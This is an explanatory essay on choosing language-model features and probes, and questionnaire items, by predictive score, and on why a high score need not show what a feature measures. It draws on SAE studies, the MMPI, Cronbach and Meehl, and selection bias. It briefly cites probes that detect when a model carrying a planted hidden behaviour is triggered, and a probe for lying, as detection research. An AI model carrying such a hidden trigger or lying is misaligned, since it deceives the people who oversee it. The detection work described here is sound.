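# Choosing Features, Probes and Test Items by Predictive Score, and What the Chosen Ones Mean

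## What is selected, how it is scored, and what the score can show

Researchers who have more candidates than they can inspect often measure how well each one predicts a label and keep the best. The candidates may be internal units of a language model, small classifiers trained on those units, or questions for a test. Each example has a label, such as whether a person or a machine wrote a text, or whether an applicant stayed in the job for a year. People then tend to name the chosen candidates after the label, calling them "a deception probe" or "an extraversion question" as if they stood for deception or extraversion. They may, but a candidate can also score well for other reasons. Researchers in psychological testing have long studied how to tell these cases apart, and researchers who study neural networks are now working on the same question.

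Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the language model Gemma-2-9B on texts written by people and by ChatGPT-3.5, and searched about 131,000 internal features for the one that best distinguished the two. The best feature, number 105150, scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It likely scored well because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers measured each feature at the last token of the text (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), so a feature that responds to full stops could help tell the texts apart. GPT-4o, which they used to describe the feature automatically, labelled it "statistical or numerical data and measurements", which fits neither authorship nor punctuation.

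An ordinary classifier trained on the model's whole internal state at that point also responded most strongly to punctuation. So the problem was in the dataset, not the search method, and no one could have detected it from the 0.82 alone.

### The terms

A feature is any measured quantity given to a predictor. Papers on language models sometimes use the word for the property being measured. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses it for a property of the input that most people would recognise. The wider statistical sense is more useful for comparing neurons with test questions, because it leaves open what the quantity measures. The intended property is what the researcher wants the quantity to measure.

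A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes for an input at a given layer, say (0.2, −1.3, 0.7) for a short sentence, though real lists have thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from that list. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses f_l(x) for the representation of input x at layer l, and g for the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a guess about some property z. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The model is trained before the probe, and training the probe does not change it.

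A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a representation using thousands of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that individual latents correspond to ideas a person can name, which single neurons often don't. The SAE used in the human-or-AI example has 131,000 latents, of which about 114 are active at once on average.

An item is one question or task in a test or benchmark. A person's yes or no answer to "I like loud parties" is one feature of that person. A maths problem gives one feature of each AI system that attempts it, scored 1 if the system solves it and 0 if it fails.

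Held-out data are examples that the researcher keeps out of fitting and selection and uses only to measure the score. A predictor scored on its own training examples can score higher than it would on new ones, like a student who has seen the exam in advance.

Two scores recur, accuracy and AUC (also written AUROC). Accuracy is the share of examples that a predictor classifies correctly. AUC is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Suppose a latent has the values 5, 3 and 1 on three AI texts, and 2 and 0 on two human texts. The AI text has the higher value in five of the six possible AI-human pairs (the exception is 1 against 2), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on a cut-off. If texts with values above 2.5 are classified as AI, four of the five are classified correctly, an accuracy of 0.8. With a cut-off of 1.5, the human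 text with value 2 is also misclassified, and accuracy falls to 0.6.

The difference between accuracy and AUC matters most when the classes are unequal. If 95 of 100 examples belong to one class, a rule that always guesses that class is 95% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5. For this reason, *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that have to decide when to speak up in a conversation, uses AUC as its main measure for probes. AUC also doesn't depend on an arbitrary cut-off. But a probe that only detects full stops can still have a high AUC if full stops are much more common in one class.

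### The selection procedure

Most of the work in this area follows the same five steps.

1. Form a candidate pool: all the latents of an SAE, all the neurons of a layer, or several hundred draft questions.
2. Score each candidate, or each set of candidates, by how well it predicts the label on the training data.
3. Keep the best.
4. Report the score of the winners on held-out data.
5. Give the winners a name, usually after reading the inputs on which they are most active, or after asking a language model to do so.

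In the human-or-AI case, Kantamneni and colleagues first cut the pool to the 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then trained a probe on each latent alone and asked GPT-4o to describe the latent whose probe performed best.

The third step, choosing the winner by its held-out score, tends to inflate that score, because the best of many noisy results is usually best partly by luck. The usual remedy is to fit on training data, choose on validation data, and report results on test data that played no part in the choice. Kantamneni and colleagues generally do this, with test sets of at least 100 examples and 1,945 on average. They acknowledge a small leak, having used test results to decide which SAE to use and how many latents to give each probe. Their defense, that they followed trends across a large number of datasets, is reasonable, but the leak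 shows how hard it is to keep test data out of every choice.

Features can be scored one at a time or in sets. The most common way to score them one at a time is the difference in means. Each latent's score is |m₁ − m₀|, where m₁ is its average activation over the positive training examples and m₀ is its average over the negative ones, and the k latents with the highest scores are selected. A second option is a single-feature probe, which fits a classifier on one latent and uses the classifier's AUC as the score. A third is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label.

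Scoring features together means judging them by how well the whole set predicts. L1-penalised regression fits all the weights at once, minimising the prediction error plus λ∑|wᵢ|, a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero weights are selected. Greedy search either starts with no features and adds the one that helps most in each round, or starts with all of them and drops the one that helps least. Neither version revisits an earlier choice. Trying every set is rarely practical, because a pool of 131,000 latents contains about 8.6 billion pairs, before counting larger sets.

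Current practice mixes the two. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes how SAEBench, a standard suite for comparing SAEs, picks the top k latents by statistics computed on each latent alone, then trains a joint probe on those k. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses the same method, with the difference in means as the selection statistic.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses small examples to show what scoring features one at a time misses. In one, two features each average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Either feature alone gives an AUC of about 0.92. Averaging them raises the AUC to about 0.98 if their noise is independent, because some of it cancels, but doesn't help if their noise is identical. The individual scores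 are the same in both cases. In a more extreme example, the label depends on whether two yes-or-no features differ. A filter on individual scores would discard both features because each is useless alone, even though together they determine the label.

A score belongs to a single feature only when researchers score that feature alone. When they score a set, a feature may be included only for what it adds to the others. Guyon and Elisseeff also separate relevance from usefulness, explaining that a good predictive set may leave out many features closely related to the label because another member already carries their information. A feature's absence from the set therefore doesn't show that it is unrelated to the label.

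### What a high score is taken to show

Researchers commonly read a high held-out score as support for four claims:

- the feature predicts the label in data like these;
- it will predict the label elsewhere, in other texts, languages or populations;
- it reflects the intended property;
- the model uses it to produce its output.

The claims are easy to confuse because papers use terms loosely. Belinkov found that papers took good probing results to show the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of information in it, often without defining these words, and sometimes took them to show how the model does its task.

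Held-out testing directly measures only how well a predictor works on data like the test data. It is a good guard against predictors that have fitted accidents of their training examples. But researchers usually make the held-out set by dividing one dataset, so any regularity in the dataset appears in both parts. If AI texts end in full stops more often in the training part, they will also do so in the test part, and the full-stop latent will pass the held-out test.

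A score can be accurate for the kind of data it was measured on without holding for other kinds, which have to be tested separately. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French.

Klein (2026) proves in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that even a perfect AUC cannot settle the claim about the intended property. Let T be the intended property and N some other attribute, each either 0 or 1, and compare the scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1. Under s₂, every example with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every example with T = 0 scores at most α. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives and have an AUC of exactly 1, even though s₂ changes with N when T is fixed and s₁ does not.

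Klein then measured how much this happens in practice. The probes were trained to distinguish surgeons from nurses in short biographies, using data in which gender matched the stereotype nine times in ten. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 probes had AUCs statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01. Klein then had a language model swap only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in each biography. This shifted the "occupation" score by an average of 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the probe, and AUC gave no basis for choosing among the probes. Training on data in which gender and occupation were unrelated removed most of the systematic shift, which suggests that the training data was the main source. Each of Klein's experiments tests a single named attribute, so a probe that passes may still respond to a different one.

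What a score shows therefore depends heavily on which negative examples the researcher supplies. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that represents politicians. If the dataset contains only names of people, some of them politicians, a neuron that responds to all political content will score as well as one specific to politicians. A neuron for people in general will also score well if the negatives are random words. *Why2Speak* reports a similar problem in its own data. Many of the examples where the model should speak came from reconstructed scenarios, and many where it should stay silent came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart. Within a single type of scenario, the score for predicting the decision before the model had reasoned fell close to the score achievable from the text alone.

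A held-out score is even weaker evidence of whether the model uses a feature. A probe at layer 20 reads only what the first 20 layers have computed, so its AUC would be the same if someone deleted every later layer and left the model unable to answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show formally in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that two models can agree on every activation and output in the data and still respond differently when someone pushes the activations in a direction along which the data never vary. Any score computed from those data is then identical for both models. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that their selection method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after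 the main analysis, as an illustration, so it shows that a higher-ranked latent can have less effect on the output than a lower-ranked one, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

Some purposes require fewer of these claims to be true. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is a misuse of a probe to conclude from its success that the model uses the information. But they defend probes as detectors, and cite probes that detect when a model with a planted hidden behaviour has been triggered, with an AUC above 0.99. A detector needs the information to be present, whether or not the model uses it, but it also has to work on inputs that its designers did not collect.

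When all the claims matter, each can be checked separately. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a particle physics paper, tests each selected latent for association with a concept, selectivity, and causal relevance. It tests causal relevance by setting the latent to zero and comparing the result with that of removing other latents that are active about as often.

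A high score on held-out data is compatible with any of the following:

- With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will line up with a label by chance, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues.
- A powerful probe may have learned the task itself from a representation that holds little of the property, a possibility that researchers check with control tasks, in which the labels are random.
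- The feature may track a correlate, as when a probe for lying responds to the instruction to lie, a confusion that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines.
- A feature in a set may be a suppressor, which has no relation to the label and helps only by cancelling noise in another feature.
- The feature may be a good one and its description wrong.
- The information may be there in the representation and play no part in what the model does.

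## Choosing test items by prediction alone: the argument and its premises

Psychologists ran into several of these problems decades before anyone searched a language model for features, because they chose questionnaire items in the same way. The best-known case is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long list of statements that a person marks true or false. Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley introduced it in 1940, and its later versions became the most widely used questionnaires for mental disorders.

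Earlier questionnaires relied on their authors' judgement. An author wrote questions that seemed to concern, say, neurosis, and decided which answers would count as signs of it. A textbook chapter, *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, gives two examples of such judgements failing. When Landis and Katz checked one inventory in 1934, 69% of normal people answered yes to "Are you critical of others?", compared with 32% of neurotic patients. Humm and Wadsworth found that only about one in four of the questions in their own inventory separated people as they had expected.

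### How Hathaway and McKinley chose the items

Hathaway and McKinley collected more than 1,000 statements from psychiatric textbooks, older questionnaires and their own clinical experience. They removed duplicates and statements they thought unimportant, which left 504. To build a scale, they looked for statements that patients with a particular diagnosis answered differently from other people.

Their first scale was for hypochondriasis, an abnormal worry about one's health, and they selected 50 patients they considered pure cases. The main comparison group was 724 friends and relatives of patients at the University Hospitals in Minneapolis. They also used 265 high-school graduates seeking advice about college, 265 skilled workers from public works projects, 254 patients with physical illnesses and 221 psychiatric patients with any diagnosis. The graduates and workers helped show whether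 a difference in answers came from age, education or social class instead of hypochondriasis.

An item passed if the difference between the groups was at least twice its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that sampling alone would produce. If shares p₁ and p₂ of two groups answer "true", and the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, the test is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

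where p is the share answering "true" in both groups together. The textbook chapter applies this to two items similar to the real ones, with 262 normal people and the 50 patients. "I am in good health most of the time" was true of 81% of the normal people and 34% of the patients. That gives a z of about 6.8, so the item passes, and "false" becomes the answer that scores a point. For "I have headaches more often than most people", the shares are 4% and 10%, z is about −1.9, and the item narrowly fails. (The chapter prints −0.60, but its counts don't produce that figure.)

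The first version of the scale had 55 items, and many psychiatric patients without hypochondriasis also scored high on it. Hathaway and McKinley took the 50 highest scorers among these patients, found the items that separated them from the 50 hypochondriacs, and used those items to correct the score. The corrected score separated the groups better when tested on held-out people (cross-validation). After further revisions, the scale had 33 items.

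Psychologists later divided MMPI items into obvious and subtle ones. A statement about good health is an obvious item on a hypochondriasis scale, since anyone can see why it is there. A subtle item has no visible connection to its scale. For example, "I sweat very easily even on cool days" is on the depression scale, and answering "false" adds a point towards depression. Subtle items were attractive because obvious ones are easy to fake. The MMPI has a K scale for the same reason, a suppressor meant to correct for defensiveness. Pearson, which sells the test, now says that the correction does not improve validity.

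### Meehl's argument

Paul Meehl, who studied under Hathaway, defended the method in his first article, *The Dynamics of "Structured" Personality Tests* (1945). *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2005) calls it an impassioned case for a strictly empirical approach to building tests. Meehl proposed treating an answer as behaviour, not as a report that has to be accurate. If people with schizophrenia deny crossing the street to avoid others more often than healthy people do, the denial helps to identify them whether or not it is true.

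Meehl did not number his premises, but the argument needs these four:

1. The purpose of the test is to predict the criterion, in this case a diagnosis.
2. The criterion labels are right.
3. The people used to select and check the items resemble the people who will take the test later.
4. Nobody infers anything from what the items say.

If all four premises are true, an item's content does not matter as long as the item predicts the label, so the item need not reflect the intended property.

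### Testing the premises

Sometimes people use a test only to predict an outcome. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because the score predicts something the employer does care about. In clinical work, however, a counsellor often has to forecast how someone will behave in a situation for which nobody has measured the test's accuracy, and so has to rely on some idea of what the test measures. Reproducing a diagnosis that the hospital has already made is useful, but people always wanted more than that from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI).

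The diagnoses were uncertain. They came from the staff of one hospital, more than a decade before American psychiatry had a standard diagnostic manual. Parisien (2021), in *Empirical vs. factorial validity in personality inventories*, defends the MMPI but acknowledges that the patients in each group shared traits or symptoms in the staff's judgement, not a precise diagnosis. When a scale was based on 50 patients, the way a few doctors tended to judge them could easily affect which items were selected. For the social introversion scale, added in 1946, the criterion was another questionnaire. Drake, who developed the scale, compared 50 students who scored high on that questionnaire with 50 who scored low, so predicting the label meant agreeing with an older test.

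Cronbach and Meehl reply to this kind of objection that a test can become better than the criterion it started from. Psychologists first valued intelligence tests because the scores agreed with teachers' judgements. But if a child now has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that the child is stupid, psychologists ask what has distorted the teachers' judgement or held back the child's schoolwork. This is a good reply, but someone who relies on prediction alone can't use it, because deciding that the test is right and the criterion wrong requires evidence other than the criterion.

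The premise about resemblance fails in two ways, the first of which concerns the population. The 724 visitors were all white, aged 16 to 55, and living in Minnesota in the late 1930s, and they remained the standard of normality for about 50 years. Parisien points out that when researchers collected a new normal sample for the 1989 revision, the MMPI-2, the norms were surprisingly close to the old ones. This suggests that the averages held up, but it doesn't show that the items still separate patients from others. Butcher (2020), in *Historical Highlights on the Empirical Method Underlying the MMPI/MMPI-2 and MMPI-A*, lists later studies that compared scores with patients' behaviour, including one from 1995 whose results generally agreed with the older literature.

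The comparison groups are a more serious problem. Hathaway and McKinley wanted to help clinicians tell one disorder from another, but their basic method contrasted patients with normal people. Anxiety, low mood and poor concentration occur in many disorders, so items about them could separate several patient groups from the normal group and end up on several scales. Nichols, in *The Trials of Separating Bath Water From Baby*, counts 259 items on eight of the clinical scales, 101 of them on more than one scale. In data from more than 52,000 patients, the average correlation between these scales was 0.59, and it fell to 0.29 when Nichols removed the shared items. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance that two scales have in common, which fell from about 35% to 8%. The shared items are disproportionately obvious ones, which help detect that something is wrong but are poor at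 identifying the disorder.

Nichols nevertheless defends the clinical scales. Depression involves mood, thinking, sleep and appetite, and some of its symptoms also belong to other disorders, so a scale that covers the whole syndrome will overlap with others. Removing the shared items also changes the scales, and the shortened versions correlated only 0.74 on average with the originals. Overlapping scales can also be useful together. The psychasthenia scale (obsessive worry and anxiety) and the schizophrenia scale share 17 items, yet Goldberg found in 1965 that a simple index based on the difference between them classified profiles as neurotic or psychotic more accurately than groups of psychologists did. Attempts to rebuild the scales without the overlap have created other problems. For example, in the version that Tellegen and colleagues published in 2003, the counterpart of the hysteria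 scale measures cynicism.

Another defence is that these are faults of the early MMPI and not of empirical keying, the general name for choosing and scoring items by how groups answer them. Butcher describes later scales with better comparison groups. In 1965 MacAndrew compared alcoholic psychiatric outpatients with non-alcoholic psychiatric outpatients, and in 1984 Keane, Malloy and Fairbank compared Vietnam veterans who had post-traumatic stress disorder with veterans who had other diagnoses. Both studies used comparison groups that a clinician might confuse with the people the scale was meant to identify. MacAndrew also cross-validated his scale, which removes many items that passed by luck. At Hathaway and McKinley's cut-off, more than 20 of 504 unrelated items would be expected to pass a single comparison. Better comparison groups largely answer the objection about resemblance, but they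 do much less about doubtful labels and don't stop people from reading meaning into a score.

People read meaning into the scores from the start. Even Hathaway and McKinley dropped a few items that had passed the statistical test because they thought the content was unrelated to hypochondriasis. Strictly, a high score on that scale means only that a person answers like the 50 patients, and clinicians came to call it "Scale 1" to avoid implying more. They still read more into the scores, and were sometimes right. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the psychopathic deviate scale, which Hathaway and McKinley built from hospital patients diagnosed as "asocial and amoral". Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and high-school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl say that any clinician who knew the MMPI could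 have guessed these results. No one could have predicted them from the original criterion alone, so the clinicians must have had some idea of what the scale measured. Cronbach and Meehl list seven such successes but don't count failed guesses, so their examples don't show how often clinicians guess correctly.

Naming a scale after its criterion can also give it the wrong name. In 1954 Cook and Medley selected MMPI items that separated teachers who got on well with pupils from teachers who didn't. According to Butcher, later research suggests the scale measures cynicism and hostility, and researchers have used it to study who is prone to heart disease.

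If content does not matter, subtle items should work as well as obvious ones on new people. Weed, Ben-Porath and Butcher (1990) reported in *Failure of Wiener and Harmon MMPI Subtle Scales as Personality Descriptors and as Validity Indicators* that scales made of subtle items failed both at describing people and at detecting dishonest answers. The finding is more convincing because Butcher is one of the strongest defenders of the MMPI's method.

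As the item about sweating shows, it can be hard to know why a subtle item is on a scale. Chang, in *Which Way is Up?*, found eight items on the 57-item depression scale that seem to be scored backwards, and blamed the rule that gives a point for whichever answer most depressed patients choose. Suppose 49% of depressed patients and no normal people answer "true" to an item. The item separates the groups well, but the rule scores "false", the answer given by 51% of the patients and every normal person. Another possible explanation is that these are the eight correction items Nichols mentions, which Hathaway and McKinley used because they separated depressed patients from other patients with high scores. If so, "false" may be informative among patients even though it makes no sense as a contrast with healthy people. The matching number is only suggestive, and a member of the MMPI-2 team told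 Chang's publisher that the team had known of the flaw and kept the rule.

Butcher notes that Meehl later modified his view that item content was relatively unimportant. Meehl's original argument still holds if the only goal is to predict a trustworthy label in people like those already studied, with no further interpretation, but most uses of the MMPI went beyond that.

### Criterion validity and construct validity

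Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper distinguished criterion validity from construct validity. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts an outside outcome. To measure it, a researcher gives people the test, obtains the outcome independently, and computes the correlation between the two. It is called predictive validity if the outcome is obtained later than the score and concurrent validity if they are obtained at about the same time. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects a construct, which is an attribute that people are assumed to have and that no single measurement defines, such as proneness to anxiety.

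In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That number and a description of the study are enough to support the claim that the test predicts sweating. They are not enough to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more when they fail. Further studies can help separate these explanations. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. These results fit anxiety much better than ambition.

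The evidence comes from a set of predictions about what the construct should and should not correlate with, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the test may be wrong, but so may the theory or the experiment. A very high correlation can count against an item. Older children know more, so items on an intelligence test should correlate with age, but Cronbach and Meehl say an item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because it would measure little except age.

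They doubted that a single number could express construct validity, though correlations can sometimes set limits. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 0.60², or 36%, of that variance reflects creativity. This lower limit is tentative because the test and the laboratory problem may also share something other than creativity. If it holds, the share that reflects creativity is between 36% and 84%.

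### Separating the trait from the method

Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. People who tend to agree with any statement, for example, will score high on every questionnaire that counts "true" answers. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. In one of their examples, the traits are knowledge of mechanical facts and knowledge of electrical facts, and the methods are verbal and pictorial items. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with itself.

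| | Verbal, mechanical | Verbal, electrical | Pictorial, mechanical | Pictorial, electrical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, mechanical | (0.89) | | | |
| Verbal, electrical | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Pictorial, mechanical | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Pictorial, electrical | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. The correlations here are substantial, at 0.61 between the two mechanical tests and 0.51 between the two electrical tests.

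Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not agree too closely with measures of something else. The 0.61 and 0.51 should at least be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.45 and 0.49. They are, but 0.51 is only slightly higher than 0.49. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but they are lower than both of these, which are 0.63 for the verbal tests and 0.64 for the pictorial ones. Scores on the verbal mechanical test correlate slightly more with verbal electrical scores than with pictorial mechanical scores. Campbell and Fiske also ask whether the traits are related in the same pattern under every method, but that comparison needs at least three traits.

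Vernon attributed about 61% of the systematic variance in these tests to a general factor, 21.5% to the verbal or pictorial form, and 11.5% to the difference between mechanical and electrical content. We can't tell from these data whether the general factor is real technical ability or comes from things all four tests share, such as multiple-choice answers and the motivation to do well on tests.

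A researcher who looked only at the 0.61 would have been satisfied. Campbell and Fiske found the same problem, often in a worse form, in most of the studies they collected. In one, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while rated courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association measure of courtesy. In another, peer ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence, but also 0.46 with an objective measure of effort. The average correlation of 0.59 between the MMPI's clinical scales raises the same concern, since the scales are for different disorders but all use true-or-false answers. Marsh (2026) extends Campbell and Fiske's method to traits that a statistical model estimates from several indicators each. This reduces the effect of measurement error on the correlations.

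### The same dispute in statistics

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, described a similar division among statisticians. Most, he wrote, assume a model of how nature produces the data, such as a linear equation with random noise, and estimate its parameters. A minority treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that accurately predicts held-out data. Breiman sided with the minority, arguing that conclusions drawn from a model are about the model's mechanism and may be wrong about nature if the model fits it poorly.

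Breiman thought that accurate predictors also provide more reliable information about the underlying process. This goes further than Meehl's 1945 argument, which sets understanding aside. But Breiman also described a difficulty for his own view. There are more than 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and several of the resulting equations may predict almost equally well while implying that different variables matter.

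Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) explains why the best predictive model may not be the true one, even when the true one is available. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of random noise in the outcome, the squared bias from using a wrong model, and the variance from estimating the model on limited data. A researcher who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while one who wants to predict tries to minimize the total and may accept some bias to reduce the variance.

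Suppose the truth is y = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + noise, where x₁ and x₂ are unrelated, and x₁, x₂ and the noise each have mean 0 and variance 1. Leaving out x₂ adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected squared error. Keeping it means estimating its coefficient from n examples, which adds about 1/n. With 50 examples, this adds 0.02, so the model without x₂ is expected to predict better, even though x₂ affects y. With 200 examples, it adds only 0.005, so the true model is expected to predict better. Whether x₂ belongs in the best predictive model therefore depends on the amount of data, although its effect on y is the same in both cases.

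## Chance and interchangeable features when the pool is large

Shmueli's example has only two variables to choose from, while a large SAE has more than 100,000 latents. With that many candidates, some will appear to predict a label even if none of them is related to it.

### How good the best useless feature looks

Suppose a researcher has 100 texts by people, 100 texts by AI, and a feature that is pure noise. With unlimited data its AUC would be 0.5, but on 200 texts it will come out somewhat higher or lower. If no two texts have the same value, the standard deviation of the AUC is

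√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀)) = √(201 / 120,000) ≈ 0.041,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts in the two classes. About two-thirds of such features score between 0.46 and 0.54.

Now suppose the researcher has 131,072 of these features, all independent. The highest of that many values is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best feature scores about 0.5 + 4.4 × 0.041, or 0.68. Roughly 950 features score above 0.6. On 200 new texts, the best feature's expected score is 0.5 again.

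The number of examples matters more than the size of the pool. With 100 texts per class, the best of 1,000 useless features would score about 0.63, and making the pool 131 times larger adds only 0.05. The best of 131,072 would score about 0.75 with 50 texts per class and about 0.56 with 1,000. A score of 0.82 on 100 texts per class, like the full-stop latent's, would be far too high to be due to chance.

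Real latents violate both assumptions of this calculation, that the features are independent and that no values are tied. Only a few latents are active at once, so most are zero on most texts. Those zeros are all tied, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking. If a latent is active on only 10 of the 200 texts, its AUC can't exceed 0.55, even if all ten are AI texts. Latents also overlap, since several may respond to similar inputs, so a pool of 131,072 gives fewer than 131,072 independent chances of a high score by luck. Both effects tend to lower the best score that luck produces, so 0.68 is probably too high for an SAE.

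High scores by luck are more common when the texts are not independent. If the 100 AI texts are 20 excerpts from each of five essays, such scores become much more common, because the researcher has something closer to five independent examples than 100.

### How selection leaks into the held-out score

Testing the top scorer on new data can show whether it won by chance, but only if those data played no part in choosing it. Researchers with few examples often use cross-validation instead of a fixed test set. They divide the data into, say, ten parts called folds, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once.

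Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, described how this goes wrong in cancer research. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and researchers wanted to diagnose tumours from a few of those genes, using a small number of samples. Some reported cross-validated errors of zero, but they had selected the genes using all the samples before dividing them into folds, so they had already used every test fold to choose the genes. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the selection inside each round of cross-validation on two published datasets, the error for small sets of genes was no longer zero.

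Suppose a researcher uses all 200 texts to choose 20 of the 131,072 useless features, taking those whose averages are highest in the AI texts relative to the human texts. Each chosen feature has an AUC of only about 0.66. But averaging the 20 cancels most of their noise, and the average has an AUC of about 0.95 if the features are normally distributed. Cross-validation that starts after this selection will also give about 0.95, although the true AUC is 0.5.

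A milder leak occurs when researchers report the validation score they used to choose the winner. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* describes both leaks and reports that a fairly large number of publications still had the more severe one, although it was already well known.

One remedy is to nest the splits. For each outer fold, the researcher runs the whole selection, including any inner cross-validation used to decide how many features to keep, on the other nine folds, and then scores the result once on the outer fold. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, point out that the inner score may be too optimistic because it is the winning score, or too pessimistic because it comes from predictors trained on less data than the final one, and that there is no reason for the two errors to cancel.

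Another remedy is to measure how high the winning score gets by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, which destroys any real relation between features and labels, then repeats every step of the procedure and records the winning score. If b of B shuffles produce a winning score at least as high as the one from the real labels, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), so 999 shuffles that all score lower give a p-value of 0.001. Shuffling leaves the ties and overlaps among latents unchanged, so the test doesn't need the assumptions behind the 0.68.

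Every step that uses the labels has to be repeated after each shuffle. In the human-or-AI search, for example, shuffling only after the first cut to 128 latents would underestimate the role of chance. Choosing the best classifier is also such a step. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* tests ten classification methods with various settings on gene data, some of it with shuffled labels, and examines the lowest error that could have been reported. It describes the effect of picking the best classifier afterwards as drastic.

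A good result on this test shows that the features and the label are related in the data. The full-stop latent would pass easily.

### Different sets that predict equally well

Chance can also determine which features are selected when many are informative. The two features in Guyon and Elisseeff's example together had an AUC of about 0.98 when their noise was independent. If the pool contains ten such features, each of the 45 possible pairs has a true AUC of about 0.98. One pair will score slightly higher than the others on any particular dataset, and a different pair may score highest on the next.

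The lasso (L1-penalised regression) is especially prone to this problem. Suppose two features are exact copies, and the best prediction needs a total weight of 0.6 on them. The weights (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.3) give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the choice among them is arbitrary. If the features are near-copies, the lasso tends to put most of the weight on whichever happens to fit the sample slightly better. The other may get a weight of zero, and a reader may conclude that it doesn't matter.

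Mullainathan and Spiess tested this on house prices, using 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, each described by 150 variables. They chose the size of the penalty once, divided the homes into ten random groups, and fitted a lasso to each group. The ten models predicted prices about equally well but used different variables, even though each group had more than 5,000 homes, enough data for useful prediction. A model can predict well with either a home's number of rooms or its floor area, for example, because the two carry much of the same information about its price.

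Gene studies often produce different sets of genes for the same purpose. *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* reports that two teams used the same data to find genes that distinguish two types of leukaemia, and one derived a set of 50 while the other derived a set of eight. *Removing the association of random gene sets and survival time in cancers* notes that the many published sets of genes for predicting cancer survival overlap little.

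To check whether a selected set is special, researchers can remove it from the pool, run the selection again on what remains, and compare the held-out scores. In the ten-feature example, removing the winning pair leaves eight features, and any two of them also score about 0.98. The removed pair may still measure the intended property, but its score is no reason to prefer it to the others. If the score falls to 0.5, the removed set held all the information that this procedure can find, though this doesn't show that every member of the set was needed. Researchers can repeat the removal until the score drops to see how widely the information is spread across the pool.

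### Random gene signatures

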